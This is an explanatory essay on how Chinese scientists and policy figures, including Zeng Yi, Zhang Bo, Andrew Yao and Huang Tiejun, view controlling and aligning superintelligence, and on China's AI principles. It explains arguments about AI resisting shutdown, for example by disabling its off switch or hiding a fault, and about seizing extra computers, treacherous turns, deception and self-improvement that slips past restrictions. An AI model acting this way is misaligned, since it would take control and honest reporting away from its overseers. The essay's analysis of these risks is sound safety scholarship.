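# Chinese scientists on whether superhuman AI can be controlled and aligned

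## Who in China writes about superintelligence, and what do they mean by control and alignment?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds people in nearly all intellectual respects. No laboratory has announced such a system, but since the mid-2010s several prominent Chinese scientists and policy figures have written about whether people could control one. In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article on whether a machine "superbrain" was possible and found no fundamental barrier to building one. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he hoped that such a machine would be less narrow-minded than humanity, and admitted that he could not tell whether angels or devils were coming.

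In April 2026, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, both from Beijing, and two researchers from North American universities spoke at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened at the US Capitol. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's own institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, reports that all four considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome if nobody acted.

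### The people

Most of this discussion comes from nine people. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. He has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction from AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that he also sits on a national committee that helps shape Chinese AI policy. Huang Tiejun teaches at Peking University's School of Computer Science and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Gao Wen, also a professor at Peking University, is the founding director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. He works on computer vision and multimedia, and Informa Tech's biography *Wen Gao* lists him as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

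The other six all have posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. He told an interviewer in July 2025 that he worries about machines that match people because they lack the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

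Zhang Bo, born in 1935, helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978 and spent his career on the theory of AI and neural networks. A notice from Tsinghua University (2026) lists him as honorary dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, though some profiles still call him dean. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, which gives him a commercial reason to stress AI's dangers.

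Zhang Ya-Qin, a multimedia and AI scientist and businessman, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research in 2020. Zhou Bowen, who works on language processing and large language models, spent 15 years at IBM before returning to China and now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026) reports that he also chairs a working group, founded in March 2026, of the national cybersecurity standards body TC260, a post that gives him a say in how China measures the risks of its most advanced models.

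Xue Lan is a scholar of science and technology policy, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Both know how governments work, so they speak from experience about cooperation and regulation. Neither is a computer scientist, and they rely on scientists when they say that a machine might escape human control.

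In October 2023, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. IDAIS is a series of meetings that end in joint statements. The fifth took place in London in April 2026.

Many Chinese authors besides these nine have written on the subject. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has written on what superintelligence means for questions about existence. Yang (2026), in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解*, also reports that some Chinese scholars regard the topic as new rhetoric or entertainment. Yang thinks dwelling on this complaint misdirects the discussion.

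### The institutions

BAAI is a non-profit research institute launched in November 2018 by Beijing's science commission and Haidian, the city's university district, with backing from the national science ministry. It built some of China's first large language models, and many people who later became important in the industry spent time there. Although its chairman gives speeches about AI safety, Logogram finds that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. In January 2026, however, BAAI included the shift from AI "hallucination" to systematic deception in its annual list of ten technical trends, and cited an international report on AI deception that it had issued with scholars abroad (勃潺, 2026, *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势*).

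Zeng works at the Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's national research academy. The institute leads a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", meaning the alignment of systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Peking University and Beijing Normal University are its partners. Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* lists guiding superintelligence toward "harmonious coexistence with humanity" among the laboratory's purposes.

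Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and both develops and tests AI models. Logogram credits it with much of the best Chinese work on checking AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Of the four bodies described here, it has done the most to investigate general concerns through experiments.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Zeng, is a municipal body supervised by Beijing's bureau of economy and information technology. Its short English name, Beijing-AISI, makes it easy to mistake for a national body like the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. China's national counterpart to those is a network of institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Beijing institute draws researchers from the Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua, and Beijing Normal University names RealAI, Zhang Bo's company, among its partners.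 Because of these ties, statements from several of these institutions are less independent of one another than they appear.

### The vocabulary

| Term | Chinese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 通用人工智能 | AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks |
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 or 超级人工智能 | AI that exceeds people in nearly all intellectual respects |
| Controllability | 可控 | People's ability to direct, correct and shut down an AI system |
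| Loss of control | 失控 | A state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system |
| Alignment | 对齐 | Making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human intentions and values |

A machine can be controllable without being aligned, or the reverse. A reliable off switch makes a machine with bad goals controllable but doesn't improve those goals. A machine that really shared its owners' aims might not need a switch, but the owners would still want one in case they had misjudged it.

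Individual authors do not always use the terms as the table defines them. Zeng explained his own usage in an interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and an English version appeared in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches the human level. Superintelligence, in his account, surpasses people in every respect and is also something like a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people may be unable to follow. His definition therefore excludes lifeless machines that the table's definition would count as superintelligent. Some of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence would be is about what the word includes.

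"Loss of control" is looser still. Chinese literature has no established definition of it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). Authors generally treat it as anything that falls short of control, so its meaning depends on where they set the threshold for control. Zhang Bo set it very high in a speech at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022. He said people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines came near human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" while the machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard it is to make neural networks behave reliably, so even an unreliable image classifier would count. Scientists who met in London in 2026 issued a statement, printed in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), that uses 失控 for the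 loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems, which would hardly include such a classifier.

### Words that mislead in translation

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to separate the two, using "safety" for protection against harm from the system itself, including accidents, and "security" for protection against attackers and, in a political setting, threats to the state. Chinese authors can leave open which sense they mean, but a translator has to choose. In the Chinese text of Zeng's interview (People's Daily, 2026), privacy leaks and disinformation are typical 安全 problems, and superintelligence must be 安全 for all humanity. China Daily uses "security issues" in the first case and "safe" in the second.

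Translating 安全 as "safety" or "security" can change what a document seems to be about. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out 安全 evaluations. These were aimed mainly at politically sensitive content, but a reader who sees "safety evaluations" in English may picture tests for dangerous capabilities. For this reason, Singer and colleagues write "safety/security" when they describe the rules. "Security" can mislead just as easily. "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" is the English title of a 2021 paper by Huang and six co-authors, but much of the paper concerns models that nobody can interpret and systems that evade human control, which an English-speaking researcher would file under safety.

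Fu Ying told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that most people in China look at AI safety on two levels: risks from applying AI, in finance or health care for example, and risks from the development of the technology itself. She also raised geopolitical interference as a concern (Tsinghua CISS, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI*, 2025). Superintelligence belongs on the second level, but a Chinese official who promises attention to 安全 may well be thinking only of applications.

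The word 意识 (*yishi*) is harder to interpret. It is usually translated as "consciousness", but in these texts it can mean inner experience, self-awareness, or something closer to independent agency, the capacity to form and pursue one's own goals. The 2021 paper recommends giving AGI a human-like consciousness as part of a plan to make it learn better and easier to interpret, but elsewhere it treats uncontrollable consciousness as one of the main sources of danger. Logogram tries to reconcile the two passages by reading the word in the first as the underlying structure that lets people learn from few examples, and in the second as a machine's grasp of its own situation and its readiness to scheme against its overseers. That reading is charitable, and the authors may not have settled what they meant.

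Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops 主观意识, "subjective consciousness". Logogram interprets this as long-term goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan, which researchers can look for in existing models. Zhang may instead mean inner experience, in which case his warning depends on a question that philosophers have not resolved, and engineers could do little with it. Logogram's interpretation bears directly on the dispute among these writers over whether a self-aware AI would be safer or more dangerous. Zhang's use of "intelligent robots" (智能机器人) can also mislead, because he sometimes means AI systems in general, with or without bodies.

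### The argument from goals

The standard Western argument for expecting loss of control does not depend on consciousness. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to give it its present form. In this argument, intelligence means skill at achieving goals, and that skill does not determine which goals a system has. A very capable machine could aim to cure malaria or to cover the Earth in paper clips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. The second premise is that some intermediate steps help with almost any final goal. More money, computing power and influence are nearly always useful, and a machine can achieve very little once it is switched off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

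Suppose a company gives an AI system one aim, to translate as many pages as possible by midnight. It will finish 100 pages if it runs without interruption, but there is a one-in-two chance that staff will switch it off at noon, after 50 pages. If it leaves the switch alone, it will finish 75 pages on average. Disabling the switch would take the time needed to translate 5 pages and guarantee the other 95. With these figures, a system whose only aim is to maximize pages will disable the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown is above one in ten, even though nobody gave it the aim of surviving. The same calculation applies if the aim is to prevent malaria cases. If the system can also double its output by getting hold of a second computer, it has a reason to do so, whether or not the computer belongs to the company.

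Telling the system not to touch the switch helps if the instruction really becomes part of the system's goal and covers other ways of avoiding a shutdown, such as hiding a fault that would lead the staff to press the button. But a very capable planner may find routes that its designers did not think to forbid. Still, the argument applies to most goals, not all. A system whose goal is to finish one page and then stop has little reason to avoid being shut down. The argument also assumes a system that pursues a stable goal over time and understands its own situation well enough to plan around obstacles. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

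Zeng similarly said in the 2026 interview that if a superintelligence's goals departed from human values, its capabilities could amplify even small deviations into catastrophe. His argument does not assume that the superintelligence is hostile.

These questions are less hypothetical than they were ten years ago. According to the London statement that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, the most advanced systems in 2026 complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and they can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They also outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in biology. By August, TIME was referring to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, about their own runaway models.

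## What did China's early AI principles say about superintelligence?

Between 2017 and 2021, Chinese officials, scientists and companies published documents on how people should develop and use AI. These documents mostly cover privacy, bias, employment and responsibility, and occasionally mention more distant prospects. The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 mention superintelligence by name. Their lead drafter, Zeng Yi, also sat on the government committee that issued national principles three weeks later. The national principles refer only to "more advanced AI".

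### The State Council's plan and the Asilomar principles

In July 2017 the State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's overview of the risks, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), covers employment, law, privacy and international relations, but does not mention machines more capable than people. It ends with a commitment to the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI.

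The State Council included superhuman abilities among its research goals. It wanted "hybrid" intelligence, a combination of people and machines, whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed" human levels. It also wanted machine sensing better than human sensing. Neither amounts to superintelligence, because a hybrid system still has a person in it and a camera that sees better than a person is superhuman at only one task. Still, the State Council treated superhuman ability as something to build and did not list it as a hazard.

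The plan also set targets for China to have its first ethical norms in some areas by 2020, an initial system of laws and norms by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a study by MERICS, a German institute that specializes in China, says the planners also called for an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration and codes of conduct for people who design AI products.

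AI researchers who met at Asilomar in California that year went much further. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has 23 points, five of them under the heading "Longer-term Issues". In those five, the drafters warned against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, and asked for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. They also wanted strict safety and control measures for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, and said superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Under an earlier point, on value alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to assure that the systems' goals will match human values.

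Zeng had studied the Asilomar list before he drafted the Beijing principles. In December 2018, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared it with 26 other sets of principles from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. They chose ten topics, including AGI and superintelligence, and searched each text for keywords and words of similar meaning. Most of the 27 did not mention AGI or superintelligence. The researchers recommended long-term planning for both so that society could prepare for the risks. A science ministry research center supported their work. Their method is crude, since a single keyword counts as coverage, and they warned that a gap may only reflect a different emphasis.

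### What people would owe to machines

The only Chinese entry among the 27 was Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018, which draw on the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy. Codes of the time generally gave people duties for the sake of other people, and Zeng's principles add duties towards machines. Heath (2020), summarizing research by the technology adviser Danit Gal in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, reports that these include giving AI privacy and not showing bias against machines. Under the principles, people and AI should also show each other respect, empathy and altruism.

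Zeng's reason was that human society is changing. He and his co-authors criticized existing codes for focusing on people and ignoring this change, and they wanted drafters to consider both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Among the texts they compared, the engineers' association IEEE held that AI should always be subordinate to human judgment and control, at least for the foreseeable future. IBM did not expect its systems to become conscious or gain independent agency. If IBM is right, it is hard to see how a machine would benefit from privacy or fair treatment.

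Duties of this kind can also conflict with control. Engineers who suspect that a system is hiding a fault to avoid being switched off need to look inside it, but a machine's claim to privacy would be a reason not to. The principles would be much easier to reconcile with oversight if that privacy covered only snooping by strangers. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, returns to the wider idea of a society shared by people and intelligent machines.

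### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the bodies that joined it: Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industrial league whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. One of the institutes was the Institute of Automation, Zeng's employer. The principles had official support because a state-backed institute released them, but they were not a government document.

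The English text of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, has 15 points on research, use and governance. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the "potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". It also recommends "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. Augmented intelligence here means people whose abilities machines have extended. Zeng's slides for a talk the next year, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (2020), help explain why the list includes it. He drew machines becoming more human and humans becoming more mechanical, with both leading to superintelligent, conscious beings.

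A separate point calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors and regions to "avoid malicious AI race". The earlier Asilomar principles were more specific about the danger, asking development teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards, as a team might if it feared coming second. The Beijing text does not define "malicious", and a reader could take the word to leave room for ordinary national rivalry. The State Council's plan had openly called for China to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI.

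The same point refers to a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Zeng told Gal, who wrote about it in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that this is the Chinese principle of harmony, in which all forms of life evolve together without competing. The phrase keeps the spirit of Zeng's 2018 principles, but the Beijing drafters left out the specific duties towards machines. They asked developers to make systems more transparent, traceable and auditable, with no exception for a machine's privacy.

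Unlike the Asilomar principles, the Beijing text does not mention existential risk, recursive self-improvement or the goals of the machine itself. It requires research and development to conform to human values, but a laboratory could follow that rule in good faith and still produce a system with goals its staff never intended. A separate point lists controllability with maturity, robustness and reliability as qualities that engineers should keep improving. The drafters did not connect controllability to the clause on superintelligence, so they never asked whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves.

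### What the government kept

On 17 June 2019 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, a body under the science ministry, issued eight principles for "responsible AI". In 2021 MERICS called them the most official statement to date of China's approach to AI ethics. The committee's members included Xue Lan, Zeng and executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. In its introduction to the Chinese text, the committee called the drafting its main task of the year and said the process included online suggestions from the public, repeated discussions among experts and several consultations.

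The same committee issued a set of ethical norms in September 2021. The table compares both documents with the Beijing and Asilomar texts, but covers only the general provisions of the 2021 norms.

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Beijing, May 2019 | National principles, June 2019 | Ethical norms, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on the risks of "more advanced AI" | No mention |
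| Control | Strict control of self-improving AI; people decide what to delegate | Steady improvement in controllability | Steady improvement in controllability | AI always under human control; a right to stop it at any time |
| Races | Cooperation between teams so that none cuts corners on safety | Cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" | No mention of a race; cooperation across borders | No mention |
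| People and machines | Machine goals that match human values | "Optimizing Symbiosis" | Human-machine harmony | Human-machine harmony |

The State Council had used the word "controllability" in 2017, and Tencent, the internet company, had included it in its own principles in 2018, so Zeng's drafters were, if anything, repeating official language. Three other ideas are more likely to have passed from the scientists to the government: human-machine harmony, the call for research on the risks of future AI, and the warning against data and platform monopolies, which appears in both 2019 texts. Even for these, copying is hard to prove, because Zeng worked on both texts and they were released only 23 days apart, so the drafting must have overlapped.

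The idea of harmony had lost much of its content by the time it reached the national principles. It appears there in a sentence about human well-being, human values and the progress of civilization, which includes no duty of people towards machines. MERICS suggests that "human-machine harmony" might be meant to prepare society for more monitoring by AI, because the 2017 plan also called for guiding public opinion. Zeng's own explanation does not support this reading, but the committee left the phrase vague enough to allow either meaning.

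The Chinese wording that replaced "superintelligence" is 更高级人工智能, literally "more advanced" or "higher-level" AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders it as "increasingly advanced AI", which suggests gradual improvement. An English version on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), taken from China Daily, uses "higher level of AI in the future". None of these sets a threshold at human ability, so even a slight improvement on current AI would qualify. The national principles would have scored zero for AGI and superintelligence on the keywords that Zeng and colleagues picked by hand for their 2018 comparison.

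The government's sentence is firmer, though, about what should be done. The Beijing drafters wrote that research on these risks "should be encouraged" and strategic designs "considered". The committee told everyone involved in AI development to keep studying and anticipating the risks, and to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. It didn't explain why it left out the word "superintelligence". Zeng had just put the word into one document and can hardly have forgotten it in the other. Perhaps his colleagues thought it too speculative for a ministry's text, or preferred a phrase that didn't commit them to a forecast.

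The 2021 norms have the strongest language on control in any of these documents. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction and to terminate a system's operation at any time. AI must remain "always under human control", and humans bear the final responsibility. The introduction cites public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, so the drafters were probably thinking of a customer who wants to leave an automated service rather than of humans losing control of AI. The right to switch off a system helps when a company refuses to do it, but does little if the system has found a way to disable the switch.

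### Principles without penalties

Critics objected from the start that such documents were not binding. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) criticized the principles for lacking concrete steps. It still found them more substantive than those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and credited the drafters with acknowledging AGI and superintelligence. CSET notes that the 2021 norms contain no enforcement mechanisms or punishments. Gal found that harmony had been discussed but not put into practice.

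MERICS found a large gap between principles and practice at Chinese technology companies. Megvii was one of the few to have set up an ethics committee to oversee its own code, and one of the listed international members said he had never joined. MERICS thinks the gap is especially wide in China because the Communist Party puts state control and political security ahead of individual rights, and because the government is often a major customer of the companies that make the pledges. An industry pledge drafted in May 2019 with the industry ministry's backing went further than the scientists had, proposing ethical reviews and supervision within the industry, but it still relied on self-regulation.

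The objection is strongest on superintelligence. A regulator can at least check a product against a privacy principle, but it would be difficult to show that anyone had violated the Beijing clause on long-term planning, which has no deadline, budget or responsible body.

The people who wrote China's early AI principles did not expect them to work like laws. In 2018 Zeng and his co-authors described principles as a way for organizations to express values and attitudes, so they left technical standards out of their comparison. Zeng's 2020 slides list principles alongside law, standards, technical guidelines and industry conventions as parts of one system of governance. On the day the national principles came out, he told China Daily that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term effects of their work. He thought educating developers and the public was the key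 to putting the principles into practice. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) described the national document as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, and the committee called it a framework and a guide to action.

By that standard the principles have had some effect. The committee wrote its 2021 norms expressly to implement the 2019 principles in more detail. Later draft measures, which CSET also translated, provide for ethics reviews of AI research. Their examples of risk areas include human health, human dignity, the environment, public order and sustainable development, but not loss of control.

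## Why do Chinese scientists think superhuman AI could escape human control?

The Beijing AI Principles called for research on the risks of superintelligence but did not explain how a machine might escape human control. Several Chinese scientists have since explained how this could happen. Some start from the fact that engineers cannot see what goes on inside a neural network, and others from the goals a very capable machine would pursue. They disagree about whether the machine would have to be conscious.

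### The engineering academy's paper of 2021

Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) with five others for a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI strategy. They complained that Chinese universities and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to AGI security. But they did not oppose the technology. Huang had argued in 2018 that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

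The authors trace the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable consciousness. Their example of an uninterpretable model is a diagnostic system running on a brain-like computer. Doctors can count how often it is right, but unless they know which factors it used, they cannot rule out that an irrelevant one affected the result. The authors' examples of unreliability are a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for its hardware, and a Wall Street "flash crash" that began with a wrong assumption in an automated system.

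The glossary from Tsinghua CISS separates two senses of 失控, loss of control. In the first, a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, and in the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The rocket was out of control only in the first sense, so it isn't a case of a machine escaping people. Uninterpretability isn't an escape either, but it makes one harder to prevent, because engineers who can't read a system's goals can't correct a bad goal before the system acts on it.

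The argument about escape appears under the heading of consciousness, or 自主意识的不可控性 ("the uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness") in the Chinese abstract. It combines two claims. The first is that people can control the initial system well, but an AGI that designs its own rules of development may do so much more efficiently than they can, and after enough rounds of this recursive self-improvement it will be far beyond their understanding. The second is that a conscious AGI would share what it learned with other machines and become much better at changing the world, while lawyers were still debating whether it was a person or property.

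The claim about self-improvement is the better of the two, and it doesn't require a system to be conscious or to want freedom. Suppose that each time a system redesigns itself, there is a 1 percent chance that the new version loses a restriction its makers built in and nobody notices. Although each step looks safe enough, the chance that the restriction is gone is about 10 percent after ten redesigns and about 63 percent after a hundred.

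The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that nobody notices the errors. If engineers inspected every version and restored what was missing, the errors would not build up. Ma Xingjun, a Fudan University researcher who works on making self-improvement safe, doubts that inspection will keep pace. He says in 张 (2026), *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, that some AI-written code and reports are already too long and complex for people to review, so they ask the AI about them without knowing how far to trust the answer. The same article quotes OpenAI's statement of September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened. The policy scholar Xue Lan raised the prospect in August in *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai business news outlet 第一财经. He argued that everyone knows what nuclear weapons do, whereas AI could well evolve by itself past a critical line,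 after which the danger would be uncontrollable.

Huang, Gao and their co-authors also make the sound point that an AGI's good behavior in early tests would be weak evidence of its later reliability, because it could work out a strategy of its own. They compare people and AGI to a principal and an agent, economists' terms for an owner and a hired manager who knows more about the business. They borrow Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that has behaved well while weak stops obeying. They also take from him their list of ways to choose a machine's motives, and their bibliography includes the American physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and others. Their agreement with Western writers is therefore weak as independent confirmation.

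For the research stage the authors recommend three remedies:

- **Interpretability.** Researchers should improve the theory behind the models, study the brain for better designs and look for a mathematical explanation of deep learning.
- **Limits on values.** Engineers should write explicit rules for what the system may do, monitor its actions and interrupt any that go against human values.
- **Standards.** Developers should standardize model designs, training methods, datasets and security guarantees.

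Once AGI is in use, they would also choose its motives in advance and load human values into it.

The paper proposes to constrain an AGI's values through rules on its behavior, which fits poorly with its earlier warning that methods based on behavior may fail. A rule might block an action without anyone having to predict what the system will do, but only if the rule covers that action. The paper later concedes that a full set of detailed rules seems impossible to get right the first time.

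Karson Elmgren, whose essay for Logogram is the fullest criticism of the paper in English, finds it meandering and perhaps conceptually confused. He grants that its three sources of risk roughly match an earlier Western division of the field, but complains that it drifts from one idea to the next, most obviously in its treatment of "consciousness", which is a danger in one section and a goal in another. The paper also predicts that meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, will make models easier to interpret. Elmgren answers that a general mechanism for learning might well be more abstract and harder to interpret than several specialized ones. The paper calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep those that score well, a feasible way to instill values. In the next paragraph, it says that reproducing the way people acquired their values would be extremely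 difficult and would require emulating a whole human brain.

Elmgren is right about the proposed remedies, which read more like notes than a plan. His criticism does much less to weaken the warnings about self-improvement and testing, which don't depend on the word "consciousness" or on any of the remedies.

### Zhang Bo on intelligence and obedience

Zhang Bo thinks that intelligence and control inherently conflict. He says that if people want to make machines more intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", in Logogram's translation, and have to allow them some freedom and initiative. His reason for worry does not depend on a machine improving itself.

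This argument clearly has some merit. A company that dictates every step to an AI agent gets nothing from the agent's intelligence, because somebody has already done the thinking. The agent is useful only if it can find steps that the company did not foresee, and some of those may be ones the company would have forbidden.

But Zhang's argument shows less than it might seem to, because people can control what a machine does without choosing how it does it, at least when its options are as limited as they are in chess. Programmers can't predict the moves of their chess program, but they still decide that it plays chess, and they can switch it off in the middle of a game. An agent with access to the internet, money and other computers has many more options, and some of them would let it interfere with the off switch. The conflict with human control therefore grows with the range of actions people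 permit. They can limit that range without making the machine less intelligent, although they would get less work out of it.

Zhang's remark at Wuzhen that people had already lost control was about unreliable neural networks, so it belongs to the first of the two senses of 失控. His examples of present harm were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. He has separately said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, which is the second sense. The Wuzhen remark supports that prediction only loosely, because an unreliable network doesn't resist control and engineers can replace it. But the remark does show that people have put neural networks into use before knowing how to make them reliable, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to wait with more intelligent machines.

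His answer is what he calls third-generation AI. In his account, the first generation was expert systems, programs in which people wrote down knowledge as explicit rules. These were rigid and could do little. The second generation learns from data and is far more capable, but it lacks robustness, controllability and explainability. The third would combine the strengths of both, drawing on knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

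If he succeeded, engineers could follow the system's reasoning and rely on it not to fail at random, which would resolve much of his complaint at Wuzhen. But intelligence and obedience would still conflict, because a third-generation machine would still need freedom to be useful. And a machine that reasons reliably towards the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that keeps making mistakes. Readable reasoning would help people catch the wrong goal only if they could still follow a machine much more intelligent than they are.

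### Zeng Yi, ants and human weaknesses

Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. The long-term risk, he said, was that people had not yet given superintelligence any "practical reasons" to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he said a superintelligence might be so far above human intelligence that it would see people as people see ants. Both statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, chose its quotations to show that prominent Chinese figures want to cooperate on the problem.

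Here too, Zeng's argument doesn't depend on a hostile machine, since builders destroy ants' nests without a thought when they lay a foundation. But most ants live undisturbed because nobody needs the ground they live on. An AI with no reason to protect people would not necessarily have a reason to harm them, so Zeng also needs a premise about conflict. In the interview he mentioned that many people expect competition for resources. The argument from goals supports this premise better, since more energy and computing power help with almost any aim.

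Another difference is that ants did not design people, whereas engineers choose what a superintelligence learns from and what its training rewards, so they have at least a chance to make it care about people. Zeng would agree, and has spent years working on how to do this, but he complains that nobody has managed it yet. His argument also doesn't show that a machine must care less about people as it becomes more intelligent, although the ant comparison suggests this if taken literally. Some people go to great trouble to protect animals that are no use to them.

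Zeng, who by then held a chair at Renmin University, repeated the warning about extinction at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) that this time he focused on the short-term risk that AI will exploit human weaknesses, which people have found no way to stop. He also said that nobody would ever build a mathematically safe AI, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions.

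That conclusion is too strong for its premise. A classic result in the theory of computing rules out any general procedure for checking what every possible program will do, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. People also rely on bridges and medicines that nobody has shown to be perfectly safe, because they can estimate the risk and recover from a failure. Zeng's argument is stronger where recovery may be impossible, as with an escaped superintelligence. He may have meant the rule mainly as a warning about responsibility, since he added that the time for loss of control would have come once people wanted to give up their responsibility.

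Three weeks later, at a meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology, Zeng gave a more concrete reason for concern. He described AI as a mirror of human society, whose behavior reflects the statistics of internet text rather than values it has formed itself. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports that Zeng's team sorted harmful human behavior into 176 patterns and had so far found fewer than 30 of them in large models. Zeng considers the remaining patterns, about five in six, to be risks that have not yet come to light.

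The missing patterns may still appear, since the training data presumably contain examples of most of them, and a model that acts in the world has opportunities for misconduct that a chatbot doesn't. But some may be absent because developers trained them out, or because they depend on something a model lacks, such as hunger or a body. The total also depends on how finely the team divided human vice, since lying could count as one pattern or as ten. The figures are useful as a list of things to test for, but they don't show that the other patterns will appear.

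Zeng's comparisons of AI to a mirror and people to ants also describe different kinds of AI. A machine that mirrors people has their faults but presumably also some of their affection for one another, while one that sees people as ants has grown remote from them. Zeng can hold both views if the mirror describes current models and the ants describe a distant superintelligence, but then his evidence about the models of 2026 has little bearing on the later danger.

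### Andrew Yao on deception

In June 2025 Andrew Yao warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". MIRI, which quotes the remark from Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, says he also called for attention to existential risks. He and other scientists had already included deception among the red lines they agreed on in 2024.

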